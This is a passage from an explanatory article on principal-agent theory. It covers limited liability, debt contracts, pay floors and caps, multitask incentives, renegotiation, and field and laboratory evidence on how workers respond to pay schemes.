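| 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
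| 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.79 | 100 | 80 | 79 | 100 | 8,000 |

Halving the difference between the chances of success with work and with slacking doubles the minimum payment that induces work and halves the principal's gain from it. Success must therefore be worth four times as much to her before she starts to pay. If the chances are equal, no contract induces work, because the agent can slack and have the same chance of being paid for less effort.

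The agent's rent is smaller if he has savings. If he has 1 in savings, the principal can pay him 4 for success and charge him 1 for failure. He then gets 3 on average, and his rent falls to 2. If he has 3 in savings, he receives no rent. If he has no savings, a better outside option does not raise his pay until it exceeds 3, because the contract already leaves him with that much.

David Sappington published an early analysis of limited liability in 1983. In his model, a risk-neutral agent signs the contract, then learns how difficult the job is, and only then decides how much to do. Suppose each unit of work brings the principal 10, and *y* units cost the agent *y*² if the job is easy and 2*y*² if it is hard, with each equally likely. An agent who could bear losses would buy the whole project in advance for 18.75. He would then do the efficient amount, which is 5 units if the job is easy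 and 2.5 if it is hard.

Under limited liability, the agent can always do nothing and lose nothing, so the principal cannot charge for the project in advance. Her best offer is to pay 27.78 for 5 units or 5.56 for 1.67 units, which leaves her 16.67 on average. Under this offer, the agent does the efficient amount if the job is easy and too little if it is hard. The menu from the example of Burkov's fair play principle, which pays 31.25 for 5 units or 12.5 for 2.5 units, would leave her 15.63.

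### Why the best contract may be a loan

Robert Innes applied limited liability to finance in 1990. In his model, a risk-neutral entrepreneur raises money from a risk-neutral investor and then decides how hard to work. The entrepreneur cannot owe more than the project earns. Innes asked how the two should divide the earnings to give the entrepreneur an incentive to work.

Suppose the investor must get back 44 on average and working costs the entrepreneur 12. The last three columns show what the entrepreneur keeps under three contracts. If he works, each contract gives the investor exactly 44 on average.

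| Earnings | Chance if he works | Chance if he slacks | Shares | Debt of 50 | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23.3 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 38.9 | 50 | 56 |

Working moves a probability of 0.3 from the worst result to the best one, which raises the agent's income by 9.3 under shares, 15 under debt and 16.8 under the all-or-nothing contract. He slacks under shares but works under debt, because debt leaves him nothing after a poor result and everything above 50 after a good one.

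The all-or-nothing contract gives the strongest incentive, but it is easy to manipulate. An entrepreneur who earned 60 could secretly borrow 40, report earnings of 100, collect 56 and repay the loan, leaving him with 16 instead of nothing. Innes therefore allowed only contracts under which the investor never receives less when earnings are higher. Under this restriction, ordinary debt is the best contract if better results are stronger evidence of effort. The argument depends on risk neutrality, because debt leaves the entrepreneur with most of the risk.

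Poblete Lavanchy and Spulber (2012), in *The form of incentive contracts*, derived the best contract from a "critical ratio", which measures the return to giving the agent incentives in each random state of the world. The best contract is debt if the ratio rises with the state, and a capped bonus if it falls. A capped bonus rewards extra output only up to a limit. Wang and Hu (2021) found that the best contract for a risk-neutral agent may also consist of one or two tiers of bonuses.

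### Floors and caps

Floors on pay also arise from minimum-wage laws and from employers' reluctance to cut a base salary. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, studied the effect of such floors on a risk-averse agent. If the floor rules out the contract the principal would otherwise use to induce a given effort, the best remaining contract pays the minimum over a range of poor results and follows Holmström's pay rule for better results. Many real contracts are similar, such as a base salary with a commission on sales above a quota, or an author's advance with royalties.

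When the agent earns more than his outside option, his pay is flat over a wide range of results. He should get no bonus for results below the level that extra effort does most to help him exceed. For a manager of a healthy firm, Kadan and Swinkels expect this level to be not far below the current share price. Shares would reward him even if the price fell a long way, so stock options are better.

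If the minimum wage rises, a shop that pays its staff just enough to keep them should raise the sales threshold for commission and pay a higher rate above it. If the staff already earn more than they could elsewhere, they get more at every level of sales. Both predictions assume that the shop still wants the same effort.

If the principal can also change the effort she asks for, a floor on payments can hurt her even if she never pays the minimum. In Kadan and Swinkels's example, the best contract without a floor makes a salesman pay the firm $10,000 in a bad period. When payments cannot be negative, the best contract may never pay less than $20,000, because the original effort is now too expensive and the firm asks for a different one. This can happen only if the firm's profit without the floor, plotted against effort, has more than one peak. In such cases, a minimum wage may matter to a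 worker even if he earns more than the minimum.

A cap on pay, unlike a floor, can make an action impossible to induce even when the agent is risk-neutral. In the example where the chance of success is 0.8 with effort and 0.6 without, the agent works only if the bonus is at least 5, so a principal who can pay at most 4 cannot induce effort. If the chance of success without effort is 0.79 instead, she must be able to pay 100.

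### What better information is worth

A principal can reduce the rent by finding better evidence of effort. Xia compares three performance measures for a firm that cannot see whether a project succeeded. The worker chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1, which costs him *a*², and the project succeeds with probability *a*. The firm wants an effort of 1. The worker's marginal cost at that level is 2, so his expected reward must be at least 2 higher after a success than after a failure.

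- Measure A always gives a report, which is correct 70 per cent of the time.
- Measure B gives a report only half the time, but the report is correct 80 per cent of the time.
- Measure C always gives a report and shows whether it is strong or weak. Half of the reports are strong and correct 80 per cent of the time. The others are weak and correct 60 per cent of the time.

With measure A, a bonus for a favourable report is 40 percentage points more likely after a success than after a failure. The bonus must therefore be 5, and the firm pays it 70 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 3.5. With measure B, the difference is 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be 6.67, but the firm pays it only 40 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 2.67. The last column of the table assumes that the worker values a payment *t* at √*t*.

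| Measure | Average pay, risk-neutral worker | Lowest cap on pay that still allows full effort | Average pay, risk-averse worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| B | 2.67 | 6.67 | 17.8 |
| C | 2.67 | 5 | 15.5 |

For a risk-neutral worker, the cost depends only on the most convincing report. The weak reports that distinguish C from B do not lower it, so Holmström's informativeness principle does not carry over. A risk-averse worker dislikes B's large, infrequent bonus, which makes A slightly cheaper than B. With C, the firm can add a small bonus for a weak favourable report and reduce the large one.

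Xia also shows that one measure is at least as good as another in every problem of a given kind if the firm can use it to produce every combination of expected rewards that the other allows. This is because a contract affects the worker's effort only through his expected reward after each outcome, here success or failure. For example, the best contract with measure B gives the worker an expected 2.67 after a success and 0.67 after a failure. To produce these figures with measure A, the firm would have to fine him 0.83 for an unfavourable report, which limited liability forbids.

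If the firm can use any payments, including fines, the comparison shows which measure can induce more actions. If payments cannot be negative, it shows which measure costs the firm less when the worker is risk-neutral. If payments must also stay below a cap, it shows which measure costs the firm less with every risk-averse worker too. This is because a very risk-averse worker may gain almost nothing from pay above some level, which works like a cap, and would refuse a contract with heavy fines, which works like a floor.

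Chen (2025) also studied the ranking that applies when pay has both a floor and a cap. According to Xia, Chen showed that this ranking determines which source of information is cheaper when the agent can choose any probabilities for the results at a smooth, convex cost. Neither author's comparison relies on the first-order approach.

These results settle a question that Holmström described as open in 1982. The statistician David Blackwell had shown that one source of information is better than another for every decision if and only if the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. Grossman and Hart proved that a source that is better in Blackwell's sense also makes incentives cheaper, but nobody knew whether the converse held. Xia showed that it does when there are two possible outcomes. With more than two, one source can make incentives cheaper in every contracting problem without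 being better for every decision, because the principal chooses only a single number, the payment, after each report.

All of this assumes that effort does not change how the agent feels about risk. In 1982, Frøystein Gjesdal gave an example where it does, and where both parties gain when the principal adds pure randomness to the agent's pay.

### Choosing what the principal sees

A principal usually has to pay for information. In *Optimal monitoring design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020), she can buy independent signals of the agent's effort at a constant price. To induce a given effort as cheaply as possible, she buys signals until the evidence reaches an upper or a lower threshold, then pays one of two wages depending on which it reached. This may explain why so many jobs offer a single bonus.

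The principal may also have to decide what kind of evidence to look for. In *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2019), she divides limited monitoring capacity between evidence that the agent worked, which she rewards, and evidence that he did not, which she punishes. When the agent expects little from the rest of the contract, he has little to lose, so the principal looks only for evidence that he worked. In *Midterm Review* (2026), pay has both a floor and a cap, and the principal chooses the date of an interim review. The agent also learns the result and then decides whether to keep working.

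Sometimes an outsider, such as a regulator, controls what the principal sees. In *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) asked which actions and payments such an outsider can bring about if the principal then picks the contract that is best for her. In the three-action example of Dütting and colleagues, action 2 costs 1 and is worth 4, and action 3 costs 2 and is worth 6. Suppose the principal sees only the result of a test. The agent always passes after action 3, passes with probability *p* after action 2, and gets nothing if he does nothing.

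With *p* = 0.5, the principal can induce action 3 by paying 2 for a pass, and the agent gets no rent. With *p* = 0.6 she must pay 2.5, and with *p* = 2/3 she must pay 3. At *p* = 2/3 she keeps 3, the same as if she paid a flat 1 for action 2. The outsider can therefore give the agent any rent from 0 to 1 by choosing how lenient the test is. If *p* were above 2/3, the principal would choose to induce action 2 instead, and the agent would lose his rent.

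## Unmeasured tasks and contracts that can be renegotiated, 1990 to 1991

In most models of the 1970s and 1980s, the principal can pay for the result she values, or at least for evidence of the one kind of effort she wants. But many jobs also include work that nobody measures. A school can test its pupils' arithmetic but has no good test of their curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied an agent who divides his effort among several tasks, some of which the principal cannot measure.

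Holmström and Milgrom had in mind a dispute about paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out.

### Two tasks and one measure

Suppose a teacher puts effort *t*₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and *t*₂ into reasoning, which no test measures. He receives a fixed sum plus a bonus of α per unit of basic skills. (Holmstrom and Milgrom considered only straight-line contracts, which they had justified in an earlier paper.) He increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs him exactly what it earns him. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of one more unit of each, then

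*C*₁ = α and *C*₂ = 0.

Let his total cost be

½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 6(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

The last term means he enjoys teaching up to a point, so he does some work without a bonus. The term ½*t*₁*t*₂ means that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. One more unit of effort on reasoning costs him *t*₂ + ½*t*₁ − 6, and he sets this to zero, so *t*₂ = 6 − ½*t*₁. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills therefore reduces his effort on reasoning by half a unit. Together, the two conditions give *t*₁ = 4 + 4α/3 and *t*₂ = 4 − 2α/3.

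A unit of basic skills is worth 3 to the school. The last two columns of the table show the value of both kinds of effort minus the teacher's extra cost. The school wants to maximize this figure because it can adjust the fixed sum until the teacher is just willing to take the job.

| Bonus | Effort on basic skills | Effort on reasoning | Extra cost to the teacher | Net value if reasoning is worth 3 per unit | Net value if reasoning is worth 6 per unit |
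|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 25.5 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 30 |

If reasoning is worth nothing, the best bonus is 3, the full value of a unit of basic skills. If reasoning is worth 3, the best bonus is 1.5. If it is worth 6, the best bonus is zero, because the gain in basic skills only offsets the loss in reasoning and the school must still compensate the teacher for his extra effort.

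The general formula, which Stole also derives, is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of each kind of effort, *r* is the agent's risk aversion and *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and *C*₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the cost of the other. In the example, the numerator is 3 − *B*₂/2 and the denominator is 1 if the test is perfectly accurate. Noise raises the denominator, which reduces the bonus further.

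When reasoning is worth more than 6, the formula gives a negative bonus, which penalises high scores. A teacher who can lower his pupils' scores without effort would then do so, so the best feasible bonus is again zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. With *C*₁₂ = −½ and reasoning worth 3, it would be 4.5.

Thus it may be best not to base the teacher's pay on test scores, even if the test is perfectly accurate. This doesn't contradict Holmström's informativeness principle, which concerned an agent with only one kind of effort. The result holds even if the teacher is risk-neutral. In the basic model the principal could sell a risk-neutral agent the whole project, but that doesn't work here because nobody can measure what the project produces.

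### When any bonus is harmful

The conflict is greatest when the agent can move effort freely from one task to the other, so that his cost depends only on the total. For example, suppose a builder renovating a house has a cost of (*t* − 10)²/2 when he works *t* units in total, so he is happy to do 10 units for a fixed fee. The homeowner values the job at the product of his effort on speed, which she can measure, and his effort on quality, which she cannot.

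Under a fixed fee, the builder doesn't mind how he divides the 10 units. If he follows the homeowner's wishes, he spends 5 on each and the job is worth 25. Any bonus for speed would lead him to put all 10 units into speed, making the job worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed fee is the best straight-line contract in such cases, even for a risk-neutral builder.

The result depends on an indifferent agent doing what the principal prefers. In the basic model, the principal could ensure this with a small bonus tied to the value of the outcome. Here she cannot measure that value, and a small bonus for speed would make things worse.

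Holmstrom and Milgrom used the result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and costly. Contracts for commercial buildings often do, and commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged another plausible explanation: homeowners often change the design midway, and a deadline would then lapse.

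### Changing the job instead of the bonus

If a bonus for one task harms another, the principal can give the tasks to different people. Suppose two factory workers have the builder's cost function, and the factory needs both output, worth 3 per unit, and maintenance, which nobody can measure. If both workers do both tasks, any piece rate for output stops all maintenance, so the factory must pay fixed wages and gets 20 units of effort, 10 from each worker. If one worker only produces and the other only does maintenance, the factory can pay the first a piece rate of 3. He then does 13 units, and the other still does 10. The three extra units are worth 9 and cost the first worker 4.5.

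Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a firm with two identical workers should make their jobs differ as much as possible in how easy the work is to measure. One worker should get the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and the other should get the remaining tasks, weaker incentives and less work. The firm should also make only one person responsible for each task, because two people who share a task both bear the risk of errors in measuring it. This analysis assumes that the firm can divide work into small tasks and group them freely, which it often can't do, since a worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care within a single task.

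The principal can also let the agent own the equipment or the business. An owner bears the loss if he neglects an asset, so he has a reason to look after it even though nobody measures his care. Without a reward for current output, he would spend all his effort on the asset, so he also needs strong incentives to produce. This fits the fast-food industry around 1990. Franchisees, who owned their restaurants, paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. But an owner also bears the risk of changes in the asset's value, so employment is better if he is very risk-averse or if that value is very uncertain.

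Finally, an employer can restrict what else the employee does with his time. Suppose an hour of his work for her is worth 10 to her, and he has a private business in which *t* hours earn him 16*t* − 2*t*². He spends time on the business until another hour there earns him no more than his bonus for an hour of work for her.

- With a bonus of 8 per hour, he spends 2 hours on his business and earns 24. The employer loses 20, so she should allow it and pay him a lower fixed wage.
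- With a bonus of 2 per hour, he spends 3.5 hours on it and earns 31.5. She loses 35, so she should forbid it.

Employers should therefore give more freedom to people whose pay depends more on performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom saw the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

Their main evidence came from Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's studies of electronics firms. Firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. The argument about ownership and the argument about outside work both predict this pattern, so the evidence does not support one over the other.

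### Renegotiating after the work is done

Even when the principal measures everything she cares about, she may want to change the contract after the agent has acted. In the earlier example, the agent values a wage *w* at √*w* and can get a utility of 10 elsewhere. Effort lowers his utility by 4 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The cheapest contract that induces effort pays 256 for success and 36 for failure, or 212 on average.

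Once the agent has made the effort, the risk in his pay no longer serves any purpose. The contract gives him an expected utility of 14, and so would a fixed payment of 196. If the principal offers him 196 before the result is known, he has no reason to refuse, and she saves 16. But an agent who foresees this offer will not work, since he would get 196 either way.

The principal would like to rule out such offers in advance, but a contract can't easily do this because courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid later changes (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026, *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*). In a 1919 case, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "those who make a contract, may unmake it."

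Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, dropped the assumption that the principal can commit not to renegotiate. They let her make a new offer after the agent has acted and before anyone sees the result. She then cannot induce high effort with certainty. If she were sure he had worked, she would insure him fully, and he would have had no reason to work. In equilibrium he randomizes between working and slacking, which leaves her unsure which he did.

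Because the principal doesn't know whether the agent worked, she has less reason to reduce the risk in the incentive contract. Suppose she offers a choice between a fixed payment of 100, meant for an agent who slacked, and a risky contract that pays 256 or 36, meant for one who worked. Either way, the agent's utility is 10 after subtracting his cost of effort. If she reduced the risk for the agent who worked, the less risky contract would also attract an agent who slacked, so she would have to raise the fixed payment as well.

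To see when this is worthwhile, let *x* be the probability that he worked.

1. Raising the slacker's utility by a small amount *δ* costs her 20*δ*, because a utility of 10 costs 100 and the cost of utility rises at a rate of 20 there.
2. The gap between the worker's two utilities can then shrink by 2.5*δ* without tempting the slacker.
3. This reduces the average payment to the worker by 8*δ*.

She leaves the contract unchanged if 8*x* ≤ 20(1 − *x*), or *x* ≤ 5/7, so she can get effort at most 71 per cent of the time. If a success is worth 500 more to her than a failure, her gain from inducing effort falls from 88 to about 63.

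The payments are the same as with full commitment, as is often the case. But Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in a working paper of the same title, found an exception that applies to this agent. If she gives him extra utility whatever he does, she can raise the highest possible *x*, because it then takes more to tempt her into insuring him. In the example, paying this rent is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than 3,430.

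The model requires a stronger tie-breaking rule than usual, because the agent must randomize with the probability that suits the principal. Fudenberg and Tirole defended this by supposing that agents differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and that only the agent knows his own level of dislike. Agents with a weaker dislike then strictly prefer to work and the others strictly prefer to slack, which looks to the principal like randomizing.

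Who proposes the change also matters. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995) found no loss from renegotiation when the agent makes the offer. The principal may then take a request for a fixed sum as a sign that the agent slacked.

Attar and colleagues have since shown that a more sophisticated contract can restore the full-commitment result, even when the principal makes the offer. The contract lets an agent who receives a new offer report it privately. A coin toss that only the agent sees then determines whether his pay rises or falls. In the example, the payments of 256 and 36 could become either 400 and 100 or 144 and 4.

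Suppose the principal offers a fixed 196 to the agent who worked. He reports the offer and accepts it only if the toss lowered his pay. She pays 196 half the time and an average of 340 under the improved contract the other half, so her average cost is 268, more than the original 212. Her best offer that he would ever accept is about 100, which still brings her average cost to 220, so she makes no offer and he works with certainty. The report and the toss must stay secret until the contract pays out, and Attar and colleagues suggest using cryptography to do this.

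### Evidence that a court cannot check

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the principal learns nothing about the agent's action before she renegotiates. Hermalin and Katz also allowed renegotiation, but their principal sees something she cannot prove in court, as when a client watches her lawyer prepare a case. Renegotiation can then make the parties better off.

In the same example, the contract pays 256 for success and 36 for failure. If the principal sees that the agent worked, she offers to replace the contract with a fixed 196, which gives him the same expected utility. If she sees that he slacked, the contract gives him an expected utility of only 10, so she offers a fixed 100. His utility after the cost of effort is 10 in both cases, so he is willing to work. He bears no risk, and she pays 196, the same amount she would pay if a court could verify his effort.

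The written contract never takes effect. It only determines what the agent can fall back on, which depends on the action he took. The contract must therefore still be able to induce the desired action by itself, so this kind of renegotiation does not help when the agent can imitate that action with less effort.

This version gives the principal all the bargaining power. Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, found a mistake in Hermalin and Katz's proof for the case where the two parties share it. The proof did not properly account for how the bargaining outcome affects the agent's choice of action. Suppose the principal and agent split the saving equally. With the contract above, the agent gets 204 if he works and 112 if he slacks. After his cost, these are worth 10.3 and 10.6 to him, so he slacks.

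Edlin and Hermalin's solution is to make the original contract riskier. If it pays 256 for success and only 16 for failure, bargaining gives the agent about 196.5 if he works and 94.7 if he slacks, so he prefers to work. The principal pays almost the same as in the first best. She can reach the first best exactly by adjusting both payments. They proved that this works for any fixed split if some set of results is more likely under the action the principal wants than under every other action.

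They also pointed out that a very large gap between the payments may require a fine that a court would refuse to enforce. And the method can fail if the action affects the bargaining, for example when hard work leaves the agent too tired to bargain well.

A principal who sees the action can still lose from renegotiation if the agent has little money. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen 2005) gives the example of a bank that lends a consumer 11 to buy a car. The car is worth 12 to him and 7 to the bank. He can work, which earns him 15 at a personal cost of 5, or take it easy and earn 8. If he does not repay 12, the bank may take the car.

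Without renegotiation, the borrower works and repays the loan, which leaves him with 10. If he didn't work, he would lose the car and have only 8. With renegotiation, once he has chosen not to work, the bank does better to accept his 8 than to seize a car worth 7 to it. He would then keep the car, which is worth 12 to him, so he prefers not to work. The bank expects to lose 3 and refuses the loan. To preserve his incentive to work, it would have to charge him at least 10 to keep the car, but he would have only 8.

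## Tests with people since the 1990s: do they respond to payments as the model says?

The theory assumes that agents best-respond and accept any contract that is no worse for them than refusing, and that principals pay no more than they have to. Economists have tested these assumptions with payroll records, experiments inside firms and laboratory games. The evidence supports the assumption about effort much better than the assumptions about which contracts people offer and accept.

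### Windscreens and trees

Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched from paying its fitters by the hour to paying them for each windscreen. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent. Profits also rose, so hourly pay had apparently been a mistake.

Only about half of the increase came from fitters working harder. The company switched at different times in different places, and some fitters worked under both schemes. According to Lazear and Oyer (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, this allowed Lazear to separate the effect of pay from other changes. A typical fitter who worked under both schemes produced about 22 per cent more at piece rates. The rest of the increase came about because the new scheme attracted faster fitters and drove away slower ones. The basic model takes the agent as given, so it covers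 only the change in existing fitters' effort.

*Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer, 2004) reports an experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. Unlike Lazear, Shearer controlled who received which kind of pay. The firm normally pays by the tree and uses a fixed daily wage on fewer than 1 per cent of days. Shearer picked nine male planters at random and divided each of three blocks of land into a part for piece rates and a part for fixed wages. Each man worked the same number of days on both parts of a block. The planters did not know about the experiment, because the firm told them that it had not agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

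The nine men planted an average of 1,256 trees a day at piece rates and 1,037 at fixed wages, over 60 working days under each scheme. Shearer estimated the gain at about 20 per cent after weighting the blocks. Every man averaged more at piece rates, by between 15 and 407 trees a day. Planting quality was the same under both schemes.

| Piece rate per tree | Trees a day at piece rates | Trees a day at fixed wages | Gain | Daily earnings at piece rates |
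|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 cents | 1,390 | 1,157 | 20% | $236 |
| 18 cents | 1,501 | 1,142 | 31% | $270 |
| 20 cents | 944 | 873 | 8% | $189 |

The firm's manager tries to set a higher rate on harder ground so that planters will work there, but he sometimes misjudges the ground. The earnings suggest that the 18-cent rate was generous for its block and the 20-cent rate was too low. The men responded much more to the generous rate, as the model predicts. Shearer's statistical analysis also attributes most of the variation between blocks to the manager's errors.

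The planters still planted more than a thousand trees a day when an extra tree earned them nothing. In a single-period model, an agent on a flat wage does no more work than he enjoys. Shearer argues that the men kept working because a supervisor was watching and they wanted to keep a job that would soon pay by the tree again. His experiment therefore compares piece rates with a flat wage backed by the threat of dismissal, not with no incentive at all. It was also short and involved few people, all at one firm.

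Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul found a gain of similar size on a British fruit farm, which Lazear and Oyer also describe. When the farm began tying managers' pay to their pickers' output, the average picker's productivity rose by 21 per cent. At least half of this gain came from managers being more selective about whom they put to work. The three figures may be similar only by coincidence, since the jobs and labour markets had little in common.

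Freeman and Kleiner found that productivity fell but profits rose when an American shoe manufacturer replaced piece rates with hourly wages. The company made many other changes at the same time, so the effect of pay alone is uncertain. The finding is consistent with the theory, in which a principal often earns more by accepting less effort than by paying for more.

### Quotas, audits and the end of the year

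Some of the clearest evidence that agents respond to payments comes from contracts that work badly. Suppose a salesman gets a $5,000 bonus for making 100 sales by the end of the year. In December, one more sale is worth $5,000 to him if he has made 99, and nothing if he has made 60 or 120. With 99 sales, he should offer a customer almost any discount to sign before New Year.

Lazear and Oyer review several studies in which people responded to the exact shape of their payment schedule, including parts that harmed their employer. Asch showed that US Navy recruiters with annual quotas enlisted more people as the end of the measurement period approached. Oyer compared many firms and found that they tend to sell more, at lower margins, near the end of their financial year and less at the start of the next. Larkin estimated that salespeople's responses to their contracts cost a large software company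 6 to 8 per cent of potential revenue.

Agents also respond to the chance of being caught. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues ran an experiment at a company that raised charitable donations by telephone. Some staff claimed payment for donations that nobody had made, and they did so more often when managers checked less. The researchers found little evidence for a prediction of theories based on the fear of dismissal, that the staff who valued the job most would react most strongly to the level of checking.

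The model's predictions about the contracts that firms offer have done less well. The model predicts weaker incentives where luck has more influence on results, because the agent must bear more risk. Lazear and Oyer call the evidence "decidedly mixed". Prendergast suggested that one reason may be that a manager's own knowledge is most valuable in an uncertain business, so the firm leaves more decisions to him and ties his pay to results despite the extra risk.

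Holmström's informativeness principle also implies that a chief executive should not gain from a boom that lifts every firm in the industry, because rivals' results are easy to observe and show how much of the executive's own result was luck. Lazear and Oyer report surprisingly little support for this prediction.

### Offers and refusals in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the agent's cost themselves and so calculate the exact contract that the theory predicts. Keser and Willinger (2000), in *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden*, had people play both roles in a simple hidden-action game. Agents mostly chose the action with the highest expected profit. Principals departed from the theory and instead followed three rules:

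- the agent gets at least as much for the better result as for the worse one;
- the agent never risks a loss;
- the agent's net profit is no higher than the principal's.

Suppose effort costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. He works only if success pays at least 5 more than failure. If he gets zero by refusing the contract and the principal can fine him, the cheapest contract that gets him to work pays 3 for success and charges him 2 for failure. His average pay is then 2, which just covers his effort, but if he works and fails, he ends up 4 worse off than if he had refused.

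To protect the agent from a loss, the principal must pay him at least 2 for failure, and therefore at least 7 for success. The average payment rises to 6, which leaves him 4 after his cost. (Limited liability alone would raise it only to 4, because it forbids fines but does not cover the cost of his effort when he fails.) If success is worth 15 and failure nothing, she keeps 6, so the contract satisfies all three rules. If success is worth only 10, she keeps 2 and he gets 4, which breaks the third rule. In that case, no contract can satisfy all three rules and still induce effort.

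This may help to explain why many of the contracts in Keser and Willinger's first experiment gave the agent too little reason to choose the action the principal wanted, as they recall in *Theories of Behavior in Principal-Agent Relationships with Hidden Action* (2002). In their later experiment, the three rules together predicted offers better than standard theory did as long as effort created a substantial gain. Standard theory predicted better when effort was so burdensome that almost no gain remained, since fairness matters little when there is almost nothing to share.

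Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein (2002) let principals combine a fixed sum with a share of the output. Agents mostly responded to the share as the theory predicts, but both sides also cared about how the contract divided the gain.

Another possible departure from the theory is *gift exchange*, in which a principal pays a generous flat sum and hopes that the agent will repay her with effort. Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, tested this in a large experiment where the two parties negotiated a contract and met only once. When effort was hidden, the amount agents chose depended heavily on whether their pair could tie pay to the result, as the theory predicts. Pairs who could not communicate usually avoided arrangements that relied on gift exchange, and when they could tie pay to the result, they typically overcame the problem of hidden effort.

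Agents reject some offers that the theory predicts they will accept. *Optimal contracts with team production and hidden information* reports an experiment with teams of two agents, both of whom had to take part for anything to be produced. The principal did not know how skilled the agents were and offered them one of three menus of contracts. Teams often rejected the more lopsided menus. Principals responded with better offers, and over time most came to propose one of the more equal menus, which agents accepted. After accepting, skilled and unskilled agents almost always picked different contracts, as the theory predicts, so the earlier rejections do not seem to come from confusion about payoffs.

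When the principal can see the action, such refusals affect her as a better outside option for the agent would. She pays more but asks for the same work. In the earlier example of visible work, she must pay 37.5 instead of 25 for 5 units if the agent insists on half the gain.

When the action is hidden, the agent's demands for fairness may cost the principal nothing. If he already receives a rent because she cannot fine him, that may be more than he would insist on. Rejected offers are then a problem mainly for principals who try to take that rent back, for instance by charging the agent for the job in advance.

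### Very small payments

In the model, a higher reward for results never reduces the agent's effort. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini 1998; journal version 2000) reported two experiments in which a higher reward reduced effort.

In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a psychometric test. Each received 60 shekels for coming. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other three groups received 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. At the time, 0.1 shekels was worth about 3 US cents.

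In the other experiment, 90 pairs of Israeli teenagers collected money for charity door to door. Each pair received nothing, 1 per cent or 10 per cent of what it collected.

| Payment | Average performance | Did very little |
|---|---|---|
| *Test* | *correct answers* | *fewer than 16 correct* |
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekel per answer | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel per answer | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
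| 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |
| *Charity collection* | *shekels collected* | *nothing collected* |
| None | 239 | 3 of 30 |
| 1 per cent | 154 | 9 of 30 |
| 10 per cent | 219 | 2 of 30 |

Among people paid for results, a larger payment improved performance or made no clear difference. But the smallest payment produced worse results than no payment. Much of the drop came from people who hardly tried. Students with at least 16 correct answers averaged 33.1 without payment and 30.7 with the smallest payment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

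Overall, the evidence for the drop is moderate. If the small payment had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time in the test and 10 per cent in the collection. Two quite different tasks gave the same pattern, which is more convincing than either result alone.

Differences between people were also large. In a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the largest gap between group medians was 13 answers, the same as the gap between the lower and upper quartiles among students who received 1 shekel per answer.

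Gneezy and Rustichini also asked other students to act as principals. Each would earn 1 shekel per correct answer and could give the agent a tenth of it. Of 53 students, 46 chose to pay. With the averages above, paying would have cut a principal's earnings from 28.4 shekels to 20.8. In the collection, 19 of 25 principals gave up a fifth of their commission so that their pair would receive 1 per cent. On average, this would have halved the principals' income.

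In a much larger experiment, DellaVigna and Pope (2018, *What Motivates Effort?*) found no such drop. People online performed a dull key-pressing task under 18 schemes. Money worked largely as the standard theory predicts, and DellaVigna and Pope report that even a very low piece rate did not crowd out effort. Appeals based on psychology also worked, but less well than money.

Of the 208 experts asked to predict the results, a sizeable share expected the small payment to backfire, but it helped. Psychologists and economists made similar forecasts. Most of the students in Haifa had made the opposite mistake, expecting a small payment to help when it did harm.

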